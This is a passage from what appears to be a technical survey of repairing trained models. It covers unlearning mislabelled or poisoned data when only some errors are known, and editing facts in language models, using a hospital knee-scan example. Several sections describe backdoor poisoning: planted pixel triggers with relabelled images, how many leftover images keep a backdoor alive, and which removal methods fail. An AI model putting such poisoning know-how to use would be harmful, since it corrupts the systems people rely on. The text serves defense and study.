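The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how much this matters. Of its 100 training knees, 90 are labeled as having spurs and 40 of those labels are false, so the true share of knees with spurs is 50%. The table gives the model's predicted probability of spurs after full retraining.

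| False labels found | Labels corrected | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 20 of 40 | 70% | 87.5% |
| All 40 | 50% | 83% |

When half the errors are found and corrected, even the best possible imitation of retraining gives a result 20 points too high. Deleting the wrongly labeled records does badly even when the reviewer finds them all, because each one is of a healthy knee and too few healthy knees remain. A model that uses the images would be less affected by this imbalance, but it would also learn from the marks nobody had found.

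### Two tests of partial knowledge

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They defined corrective unlearning as removing the effect of bad training data from a model when the developer has identified only part of that data. In unlearning for privacy, people name the records they want removed, so retraining without those records is the right standard by definition. A developer correcting errors has no complete list of the bad records. Goel and colleagues assume that the known errors are a random sample of all the errors, as they would be if the hospital group checked files chosen at random. They measure accuracy on new cases of the affected kind, and separately on everything else.

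The first test swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes of photographs, such as cats and dogs. Unclear labelling guidelines could cause the same confusion. The second test planted a backdoor by adding a few white pixels to the corner of 1% of the training images and relabelling those images as one chosen class. Five methods, including full retraining without the known bad records, then received between 10% and 100% of the bad records.

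Retraining worked steadily better on the swapped labels as the known share grew, but on the backdoor it brought no improvement below 80%, and even 80% did not remove the fault. This is largely because of the number of bad images left over. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set is 500 images, so finding 80% of them leaves 100, and Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 100 images in a separate run. The leftover images all pair the white pixels with the wrong label, and after deletion no other training image shows the pixels with a right label.

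The swapped labels do face opposition. At the start, half the cats and half the dogs have the wrong label, so the labels contain no information about which animal is which. If the developer finds a share $s$ of the wrong labels and deletes those records, the wrong share of the remaining cat and dog labels is

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

which is a third when $s$ is 0.5 and a sixth when $s$ is 0.8. The right labels are in the majority as soon as deletion begins.

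The hospital group's errors could resemble those in either test. Other readers labeled similar healthy knees correctly, and those labels counteract the false ones. But if the careless reader handled all the files from one scanner, the model could learn to treat that scanner's logo as a sign of spurs, and a few dozen overlooked files might be enough to preserve the association. Later researchers have accepted the general point. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats that a model retrained in the ordinary way is not the gold standard when only some of the wrong labels are known.

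### Shrinking the weights behind a backdoor

One of the five methods removed the backdoor with only 10% of the bad images identified. This was Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which comes from *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) and involves no further training. For each weight, the program averages the squared gradient over the known bad records, which gives a rough measure $I^{\text{bad}}$ of how much the weight matters to them. It computes the same measure, $I^{\text{all}}$, over the whole training set. If $I^{\text{bad}}$ is more than $a$ times $I^{\text{all}}$, the program shrinks the weight:

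$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \min\!\Big(\frac{b\,I^{\text{all}}}{I^{\text{bad}}},\,1\Big)\,\theta$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$. If both are 50, a weight that matters 500 times as much to the known bad images as to the whole training set shrinks to a tenth of its value, and a weight that matters 40 times as much stays the same. The whole training set also includes the undiscovered bad images, but too few to change its average much. They rely on the same weights as the known ones, so shrinking those weights disables the backdoor for both.

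SSD took 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. However, when it removed backdoors, it also lowered accuracy on other images by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it did nothing to correct the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues looked at the importance ratios to find out why. A few weights in the backdoored network had ratios of around 800, while none reached 200 in the network trained on swapped labels. Confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread over too many weights for SSD to isolate. The results also somewhat overstate how well SSD works, because the researchers picked the best of 50 settings for each result.

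Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, made the method less destructive. They suspected that much of the damage came from weights whose importance to the ordinary data looked close to zero only because of estimation error. Dividing by such a small number gives a huge ratio, so the program shrinks a weight that the model needs. Their version uses a measure with fewer extreme values and searches for the right strength automatically, guided by the model's accuracy on the known bad images. In backdoor tests where they knew anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images, it repaired 93.7% of the poison on average, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy in these tests fell from 5.68% to 1.41%.

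### Patterned and scattered errors

The outcome depends on the share of errors found and also, according to *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), on how much the errors have in common. A leftover random error mostly affects the model's answer for that one record, but a few leftover backdoor images are enough to teach the model a pattern, which it then applies to every image with the same pixels.

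This fits a later experiment by Santana and Cordeiro, who varied the known share of random label errors from 25% to 100%. Accuracy rose steadily with the known share for all three methods they tried, and even partial knowledge made the model substantially more accurate than the uncorrected one. The 80% failure therefore seems specific to strongly patterned errors rather than typical of partial knowledge.

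REM is designed for both kinds. It has four steps:

1. Add spare units with random weights to the trained network.
2. Train the original part away from the wrong labels of the known bad records, until it no longer predicts them. This also harms its general accuracy.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data to restore that accuracy. Each record uses the original part and its own random selection of spare units, but all the known bad records share one selection. The shared units are an easy place for the network to store the error, and continued training away from the wrong labels discourages it from storing the error in the original part.
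4. Remove the spare units.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, swapped labels or a backdoor. The table shows averages over all three kinds of error and over ten settings, in which between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images were known.

| Model | Corrupted images classified correctly (%) | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 35.3 | 89.9 |
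| Retrained without known bad records | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Trained away from known wrong labels | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Test accuracy alone barely distinguishes the uncorrected model from REM, because the damage is concentrated in a small set of images. Even the crude method in the third row repaired more of those images than retraining did, although it failed on some kinds of error, which the averages don't show.

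### Trusting the records that the model fits best

A developer can also start from records that are probably right, which avoids the need for a list of errors. Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, take the 1,000 training records on which the model has the lowest loss and assume that their labels are correct. SAP (scaled activation projection) runs these records through the network and collects the inputs to each layer. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions in which those inputs vary and the share $\sigma_j$ of the variation that each direction accounts for. With these directions as the columns of $U$, the new weights of the layer are

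$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,U\Lambda U^\top, \qquad \Lambda_{jj} = \frac{a\,\sigma_j}{(a-1)\,\sigma_j + 1}$$

The number $a$ sets how much of each direction's strength is kept. At the recommended value of 30,000, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation keeps 99.7% of its strength, while one that accounts for a millionth keeps about 3%. The layer therefore responds only weakly to directions that contribute little to the trusted records, and Kodge and colleagues expect to find the traces of memorised errors in those directions.

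With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, SAP raised one network's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Fine-tuning on 5,000 records known to be correct gave 85.2%, and retraining without any of the wrong labels gave 92.5%. Across all the tests, SAP closed about 40% of the gap between the uncorrected and retrained models on CIFAR-10 and about 20% on CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 69.1% to 71.4%.

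A low loss shows only that the model agrees with a label. The knee model has learned the careless reader's habit, so it may have a low loss on the false spur marks, and SAP would then count them among its trusted records. Kodge and colleagues say experts could choose the trusted records instead, but consider this impractical for large datasets. A radiologist could probably check 1,000 knees, but the group could then also fine-tune the model on them.

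### Following the links between records

In some datasets, the records are connected, and the connections help show how far an error has spread. A graph neural network classifies the items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. A wrong label on one paper can therefore distort the predictions for others. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Cognac for such models.

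To find the items that the known errors have affected most, Cognac inverts the features of the known bad items, runs the network again, and selects the nearby items whose outputs change most. It then adjusts the network so that its internal representation of each selected item moves away from those of the bad items and towards those of the selected item's other neighbours. It alternates these adjustments with ordinary training on the remaining labels and training away from the known wrong ones.

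With only 5% of the bad data identified, Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy on the affected classes and did better than retraining without the known errors. It is about eight times more efficient than retraining. On a network of computer scientists, Cognac raised accuracy on the affected classes from 44.3% to 79.3%, compared with 90.1% for a model trained on entirely correct data, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 82.3%. On a citation network, Cognac scored higher on the affected classes than the model trained on correct data, 75.5% against 71.1%, but lost four points on the other classes.

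The method relies on linked items usually belonging to the same class, and Kolipaka and colleagues tested it mainly on networks where they do. X-rays have no such links. The hospital group could link knees that look alike, but if it measured similarity using the model's own representations, the links might repeat the model's mistakes.

### Subtracting a simulated error

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, deliberately make the model worse in order to learn how to make it better. Their method needs no original training data, but the developer must know what kind of error to look for. The hospital group, for instance, would collect some healthy knees, mark them all as having spurs, and fine-tune the model on them until it made the mistake even more readily. If $\theta_{\text{worse}}$ denotes the resulting parameters, the corrected ones are

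$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \hat\theta)$$

The method assumes that the original errors moved the weights in roughly the same direction as the simulated ones. For a backdoor, the developer picks the smallest $\alpha$ that reduces the attack's success rate on the simulated images to 1%. With wrong labels, there is no attack success rate to measure, so Mozafari and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ at which images with similar internal representations most often receive the same prediction, with a penalty if the model predicts too few classes.

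In a test using a pretrained image network and CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong at random, subtraction raised accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%. Fine-tuning on the same small set of correctly labeled images gave 95.6%, and training without any wrong labels gave 98.5%. Across all the wrong-label tests on this network, subtraction closed an average of 69% of the gap between training with and without wrong labels, and fine-tuning closed 65%. For networks trained from random weights, the figures were 35% and 31%. Subtraction was far better against backdoors, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to between 0.4% and 1.7%, while fine-tuning left it at 100%. However, subtraction also lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 to 8.3 points. The rank-one edits described earlier also disable backdoors, but they require a clean copy of a corrupted image.

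In most of these tests, the researchers simulated the same kind of error they had planted. Nobody knew the true error pattern in Clothing1M, so they simulated random errors. On that dataset, subtraction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images raised it to 71.6%. On this evidence, fine-tuning is the better choice if a radiologist can supply correct marks for a thousand knees.

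The subtraction can also remove correct knowledge. As $\alpha$ increases, the model starts to change its answers on training images thought to be correctly labelled. Mozafari and colleagues inspected the images whose answers changed first and found that many were mislabelled or ambiguous, but the rest were unusual examples with few others like them. The same happened with models trained on datasets without added errors. A model could therefore stop recognising a patient's real but oddly shaped spur.

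### Deleting known errors or relabelling them

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests in which the methods never received the right labels for the known bad records.

| Study | Share of bad records known | Treatment of the known bad records |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 10–100% | Deletion, weight shrinking, or training away from the old outputs |
| Schoepf and colleagues (REM) | 10–100% | Training away from the wrong labels, then redirection |
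| Kodge and colleagues | None | None needed |
| Kolipaka and colleagues | 5–100% | Training away from the wrong labels |
| Mozafari and colleagues | None | Simulated errors instead |
| Santana and Cordeiro | 25–100% | Deletion or training away from the wrong labels |
| Warnecke and colleagues | 100% | Correct labels |

Goel and colleagues left out relabelling because developers often cannot obtain the right labels. The hospital group can, and relabelling may change the strongest result against retraining. When a developer finds and deletes 400 of 500 backdoor images, the remaining 100 images with white pixels all have the wrong label. Correcting the 400 labels instead would leave the model with 400 correctly labelled images that contain the same pixels. Retraining might then teach it to ignore the pixels, although none of these studies tried this.

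One of Goel and colleagues' tests supports this reasoning. They planted a backdoor in a model that sorts lymph node scans into those with and without cancer. A method called SCRUB, which trains the model away from its old outputs on the known bad records, had done poorly against backdoors in tasks with many classes unless most of the bad images were known. On the scans, it worked well even when only a small share was known. When there are only two classes, as with a yes-or-no spur mark, moving away from the wrong label means moving towards the right one. Retraining without the known bad scans still failed until the developer knew about most of the bad scans.

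Training a model against a wrong label can help even when the right label is unknown. In one of Santana and Cordeiro's tests, 30% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image's content, and all the errors were known. Fine-tuning without the bad records reached 61.4% accuracy, while giving those records random labels first reached 65.1%. Correction also beat deletion in the death-investigation study described earlier, where the reviewers may well have missed some errors. But Warnecke and colleagues' test on photographs with flipped labels showed that correct labels do not guarantee a full repair.

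### Whether to look for more errors first

Every method that tries to correct the unknown errors relies on an assumption about them. SSD works if they act through the same few weights as the known errors, SAP if the model fits them poorly, and subtraction if the developer can imitate them. Goel and colleagues assume that the known errors are a random sample of all the errors, which can also be false. For instance, an audit based on a model's predictions mostly finds isolated mistakes, so the known errors may differ considerably from the unknown ones.

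A wrong guess is hard to detect because the developer has no agreed target to compare the corrected model with. In experiments, researchers can use a model trained on clean data as the target, but only because they planted the errors themselves. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup point out that if the validation set contains the same errors as the training data, a successful correction looks like a loss of accuracy. The hospital group would again need a test set with trusted marks, including enough knees of the affected kind.

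The hours spent tuning such a method might be better spent finding more errors. Known errors can help locate the rest. Goel and colleagues expect this to be easy when the errors follow a simple pattern and many are known, but it may be impossible when few are known and the pattern is subtle. The hospital group has a strong clue, because one reader made all the false marks it knows of.

Suppose that reader handled 2,000 files. After correcting the errors she has found, the radiologist could check 300 of the remaining files at random. If all 300 are right, the error rate among the rest is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence), or at most about 20 files. The same check on a random 300 of all 36,000 files could still leave about 360 errors, roughly as many as the group started with. Once she has narrowed the search to one reader and few errors are left, it is again reasonable to use the retrained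 model as the target for methods that need less computation.

This helps less against an attacker, who chooses bad records that are hard to find and may need only 100 of them. It doesn't help a developer who no longer has the training data. In those cases, a method that works from a few examples may be the only option, though it may not remove everything. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) summarises experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which traces of a poisoning attack remained in the model after unlearning.

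## Whether a correction reaches other cases without harm

The methods in the previous section try to extend a correction from the errors an audit has found to those it has missed. Any correction also raises the question of whether it will extend to new inputs. A test-time override leaves other patients' grades unchanged, so it neither harms nor repairs them. Changing the parameters may also correct the grades of similar knees, but it may make the model miss a real spur in another patient. Researchers disagree about whether any method extends a correction to other cases without doing harm. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the correction is usually a changed fact.

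### Four measures

Suppose a language model gives the wrong birthplace for a scientist, and a developer changes it to Turin. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define four measures of the result:

- Reliability is the share of corrected questions that the model now answers correctly, such as "Where was she born?"
- Generalization is the same share for rephrased questions, such as "What is her place of birth?"
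- Portability is the share of correct answers to questions that depend on the correction, such as "In which country was she born?"
- Locality is the share of unrelated questions to which the model gives the same answer as before.

For the hospital group, reliability measures whether the model is correct on the knees the group relabelled, and generalization measures whether it is also correct on new knees with the same misleading shadow. Portability measures whether the severity grade, which depends on the spur value, changes to match. Locality measures whether predictions for all other patients stay the same. A test-time override scores perfectly on locality and zero on generalization.

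### Remembering past overrides

A middle course is to leave the parameters alone, store each correction, and apply it again when a similar input arrives. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, built such a memory for concept bottleneck models. Write $e(x)$ for the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept predictor when it processes image $x$. When a user overrides some concepts, the program stores $e(x)$ together with the values the user entered. For a new image $x'$, it finds the closest stored entry and reuses those values if

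$$\|e(x') - e(x)\| \le t$$

Otherwise the model's own prediction stands. The developer looks for the largest threshold $t$ at which reusing corrections does not lower overall accuracy on examples with known answers.

The table gives the percentage of images that the final model classified correctly. In the digit tests, the concept is the digit and the label is whether it is odd or even.

| Test | Uncorrected | With memory | Fine-tuned on the same corrections |
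|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

The bird test was easy for the memory, because it stored corrections for the original photographs and was then tested on distorted copies of them. Fine-tuning still did better than the memory on the birds and the coloured digits, but it needed several passes over the data. After a single pass, it did worse than the memory in all three tests.

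Matching by similarity can miss mistakes and can also apply corrections where none are needed. The memory left between 64% and 87% of the model's mistakes uncorrected because no stored case was close enough. It also applied corrections to 1% to 3% of the images that the model had classified correctly. Because correct predictions far outnumber mistakes, these images made up 20% to 23% of those that received a correction in the two tests on digits. Reuse still helped overall, raising accuracy on the images that received a correction to between 86% and 94%. That accuracy fell as Steinmann and colleagues added more corrections, because a fuller memory has more chances to match the wrong case.

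The memory works best against systematic faults. On ordinary digits, the model's few errors had little in common, so the memory could not reuse its corrections. The false spurs are systematic, but correcting them this way carries a particular risk because the distance depends on the model's own internal representation. A model that has learned to treat a shadow as a spur may represent the two almost identically, so a stored "no spur" could be wrongly applied to a real spur. If real spurs of that kind are rare, missing them would barely lower overall accuracy, so the hospital group should also use knees with confirmed spurs when choosing $t$.

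### Stored corrections for language models

A language model can use stored corrections in several ways. GRACE (2023) stores a replacement for the activation at one layer and applies it when the incoming activation is close to a stored key. Retrieval methods instead store text, search it for passages that match the user's question, and add those passages to the prompt.

How closely an input must match a stored correction matters as much here as it does for images. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRACE scored 99.8% on corrected questions when the test prompt was identical to the stored one. Adding a task instruction before the question reduced this to 41.2%, even with lenient scoring. Requiring a close match protects unrelated questions but may also exclude the question the developer meant to correct.

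### Consequences of a changed fact

Facts are linked, so a model that learns that a singer has a different mother should also change its answer about his siblings. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences in six ways. Some questions followed logically from the edit or combined it with another fact, and some used another name for the same person. Others checked that the edit had not changed facts that should stay the same. They counted only successful edits and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

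On randomly chosen facts, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters scored an average of 48.7% after ROME, the rank-one edit for single facts. The unedited model scored 82.5% when the prompt began with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. In a hospital, declining to answer is usually safer than giving a wrong or irrelevant answer. The unedited model with the fact in its prompt declined in 71% of its failures and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 18%, compared with 45% and 34.5% for the ROME-edited model.

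This comparison gave the prompt method a large advantage, because the experimenters supplied the right fact with every question. A working system has to find that fact among everything it has stored. For example, to answer a question about the country where someone was born, it must identify a stored correction about a town as relevant.

*RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls as the number of logical steps from the edit grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit to the facts that depend on it, which helps only if someone can state the rules.

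### Tests that gave away the answer

Early papers often reported near-perfect editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues tested six editing methods on questions that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had answered wrongly, restoring the original model before each edit. On average, 38.5% of the edits worked, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

Two testing practices explain most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the correct previous tokens instead of the ones it produced. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with the wrong name, the tester substitutes "Wilhelm" and lets it continue, so the early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer.

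The other practice was to cut the output off at the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. After truncation, only the correct "April 1st" remained. In a controlled test on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, ROME scored 95.4% with truncation and 47.8% when the model could finish its answer. Adding a task instruction to the prompt helped the model stop at the right place, but ROME still scored only 55.6%.

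The edits did have some effect. ROME often got the right name into the output, but the model then added something false. Users see the whole answer, so tests should score all of it.

### Two comparisons that disagree about retrieval

Ren and colleagues had models write complete answers, which another language model judged. They compared parameter edits with SCR (selective contextual reasoning), a simple retrieval method. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered correctly after over a thousand successive edits.

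| Method | Corrected questions | Rephrasings | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| ROME or MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 16.0 |

The last column appears to show accuracy on unrelated questions. It can't be locality as the paper defines it, because an unedited model's answers always match its own and it would score 100%. If so, AlphaEdit reduced accuracy from 14.3% to 8.4%, which is a serious loss but far from a total one. GRACE also lost a little accuracy, although it doesn't change the original parameters, presumably because some stored corrections matched the wrong questions.

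The pattern was the same on the larger and newer Qwen3-14B. ROME corrected 68.5% of questions after a single edit, but under 0.1% after the whole sequence. SCR corrected 85.4% and answered 29.5% of the questions about consequences. Edited versions of a model trained to reason step by step often returned to the old fact during their reasoning, even when the edit had changed the immediate answer.

Retrieval does much worse in *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), which updated five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with 283 results from recent cancer trials, in 48 weekly batches. Each result is a finding that one treatment is better than, worse than or no different from another for a given condition. *MedKIT* tests the models with rephrased questions, questions that swap the two treatments, requests for a free-text comparison, and requests for a treatment recommendation that don't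 mention the comparison.

The table shows the average change in score across the five models, in percentage points. MEMOIR writes corrections into a side memory that a gate turns on for matching inputs. SEEKR fine-tunes small sets of added weights and replays some earlier examples.

| Method | Original question | Rephrased | Treatments swapped | Free-text comparison | Recommendation | Unrelated cancer facts |
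|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 | −27 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Keyword retrieval | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right abstract supplied | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 | not reported |

Of the methods that had to work without help, fine-tuning spread the corrections furthest. SEEKR's average loss on unrelated facts came almost entirely from one medical model, which lost 21 points, while the other four barely changed. The models could repeat the new result, but none of these methods usefully improved their free-text comparisons or recommendations.

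The last row may explain why the two papers reach different conclusions about retrieval. When Thede and colleagues gave the model the abstract of the right trial, scores rose on every kind of question, including recommendations. But keyword search usually failed to find that abstract. The index also held all the older evidence, much of it about similar treatments, and the right abstract was among the top three results for only 40% of the original questions. It was never among them for recommendation questions, because those do not name the treatments. Ren and colleagues mostly asked about named people and things, which are much easier to look up.

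So when the system finds the stored text, the model can also apply the correction to questions that follow from it, while fine-tuning is more dependable for close variations of the original question. Finding the text is not always enough. Even with the right abstract, the models gained only 28 points on the original question, less than half as much as with SEEKR.

MEMIT's heavy losses also need some qualification, because a treatment comparison does not fit neatly into the subject, relation and object format that the method is designed for. When Thede and colleagues tried MEMIT on ordinary facts from Wikidata, an online database, it gained 38 points on the corrected questions and lost only 2 on unrelated ones.

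### Hundreds of edits in a row

A single edit usually does little visible harm, but repeated edits to the same model cause problems. In tests by Yang, Sun and colleagues, models edited 1,000 times in succession with ROME or MEMIT correctly answered at most 0.2% of the corrected questions. With FT-M, a fine-tuning method, the three models tested correctly answered 40.5% on average but kept between 0.4% and 20.4% of their unrelated answers. With GRACE, they kept all of their unrelated answers but correctly answered about 2% of the corrected questions.

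FT-M's result contrasts with FT-L's zeros in the table above, so knowing that a method uses fine-tuning is not enough to predict how well it will last. Batch size also matters, since MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M did best with one edit at a time. However, no setting in Yang, Sun and colleagues' batch-size tests on Llama 3 reached 30%.

The cancer trials show the same forgetting on a smaller scale. With MEMOIR, the gain was about 47 points on questions the model had just learned but only 17 on earlier ones. With SEEKR, it fell from 51 to 30, even though SEEKR replays old examples. Editing also damaged abilities unrelated to medicine. Across a broad range of knowledge and reasoning tests, Thede and colleagues measured an average loss of 79% for AlphaEdit and 36% for MEMIT, compared with under 6% for the three fine-tuning methods.

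Ren and colleagues found AlphaEdit much less destructive. A reasoning model kept almost all of its mathematical ability after 100 AlphaEdit edits. They also report that the method is sensitive to its settings and to the model's design, and that it did not work at all on two of their models. A developer would therefore have to test it on the model they plan to edit instead of relying on either result.

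Their explanation for the accumulating damage concerns directions in which a layer's activity normally varies very little. Let $s$ be the typical size of the activity along one direction and $c$ the change that an edit causes along it. The relative change is

$$R = \frac{|c|}{s}$$

A change of 0.01 hardly matters where activity typically has size 1, but it is as large as the activity itself where the typical size is 0.01. If $T$ edits each cause a relative change of $R$ in the same direction, the total relative change is $T$ times $R$. Later layers then receive activity unlike any that occurred in training.

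The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. After a single edit to Llama 3.1, $R$ exceeded 1 in over 99.9% of directions in every layer reported for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Yet models usually still work after one edit, and the model edited with AlphaEdit still worked after a thousand, while those edited with ROME and MEMIT did not. Ren and colleagues also show that accuracy falls as $R$ rises over a series of edits, but anything else that grew with the number of edits would show much the same correlation. They call the theory a hypothesis that further work could refute.

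Several recent methods are designed to postpone the damage. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) replays earlier edits and constrains the gradient so that new edits disturb old ones less. *HiEdit* (2026) changes different parameters depending on the edit, and reports improvements over earlier methods across 8,000 edits made one at a time. It also finds that some competing methods with excellent scores on unrelated facts (locality) had mostly failed to make the edits. Because a method that changes nothing has perfect locality, the locality score means little without the other scores.

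Performance can still drop within a few dozen edits. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) outperformed competing methods through 40 successive edits on one model, with an overall score of 64.9%. On another model, its score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. The hospital group has several hundred corrections to make, many more than the 40 edits reported here.

### The cost of keeping corrections outside the model

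Researchers who work on parameter editing object to stored corrections. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) argues that retrieval depends on search quality, takes up space in the prompt and slows the system down. That paper and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) also criticise methods that keep corrections in added memories or networks for accumulating entries without removing outdated ones. An edited model needs no search and, if its architecture is unchanged, runs as fast as before.

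The measurements partly support the complaint about speed. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, GRACE, MEMOIR and another side-memory method took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer one set of test questions, while most models that ran on standard high-speed software took 2 to 10 seconds. The side-memory methods were slower mainly because this software did not support them. Text retrieval ran on it and was only somewhat slower than an edited model, mainly because its prompts were longer. Edits also take time to make, whereas adding a passage to an index takes almost none.

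The strongest argument for storing corrections in a memory is that someone can inspect and undo them. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a user who discovers a wrong override can delete it from the memory, but cannot easily remove it from a fine-tuned model. They also doubt that search time will become a problem, because existing software can search millions of entries and people enter overrides by hand. Outdated entries are a nuisance, but a developer can find and delete them. The nearest equivalent for a sequence of weight edits is to restore a copy of the model saved before the unwanted edit and repeat every later edit.

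Some methods combine the two approaches. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes a method that retrieves a stored fact and lowers the probability of the outdated answer as the model writes. This addresses cases where the prompt contains the correct fact but the model still repeats what it learned in training.

### From facts to labels

Some of these problems arise only because facts are linked or because language models write sentences. Teacher forcing is not an issue for a classifier that outputs one grade, because there are no later tokens to protect. A spur mark also has few logical consequences, and the label predictor already computes the main one, the grade. The poor scores on consequences are therefore weak evidence about the knee model, provided that the false marks have not also distorted its label predictor.

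The model should also forget less. Thede and colleagues note that replaying one trial result does not help a model retain another, because the facts are largely independent. The false spurs, by contrast, have a common cause, so each corrected knee supports the same change. The hospital group can also correct all the knees at once instead of making hundreds of separate edits. Over Lin and colleagues' ten rounds of edits to a bird classifier, the gap from the retrained model did not widen, which fits this expectation.

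The side effects are more likely to carry over. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted changes come mainly from correlations in a model's internal representation. Image classifiers have such correlations too, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of one made it less accurate on ordinary photographs. For the knee model, the cases most at risk are those it represents most like the false spurs, which probably include knees with small real spurs.
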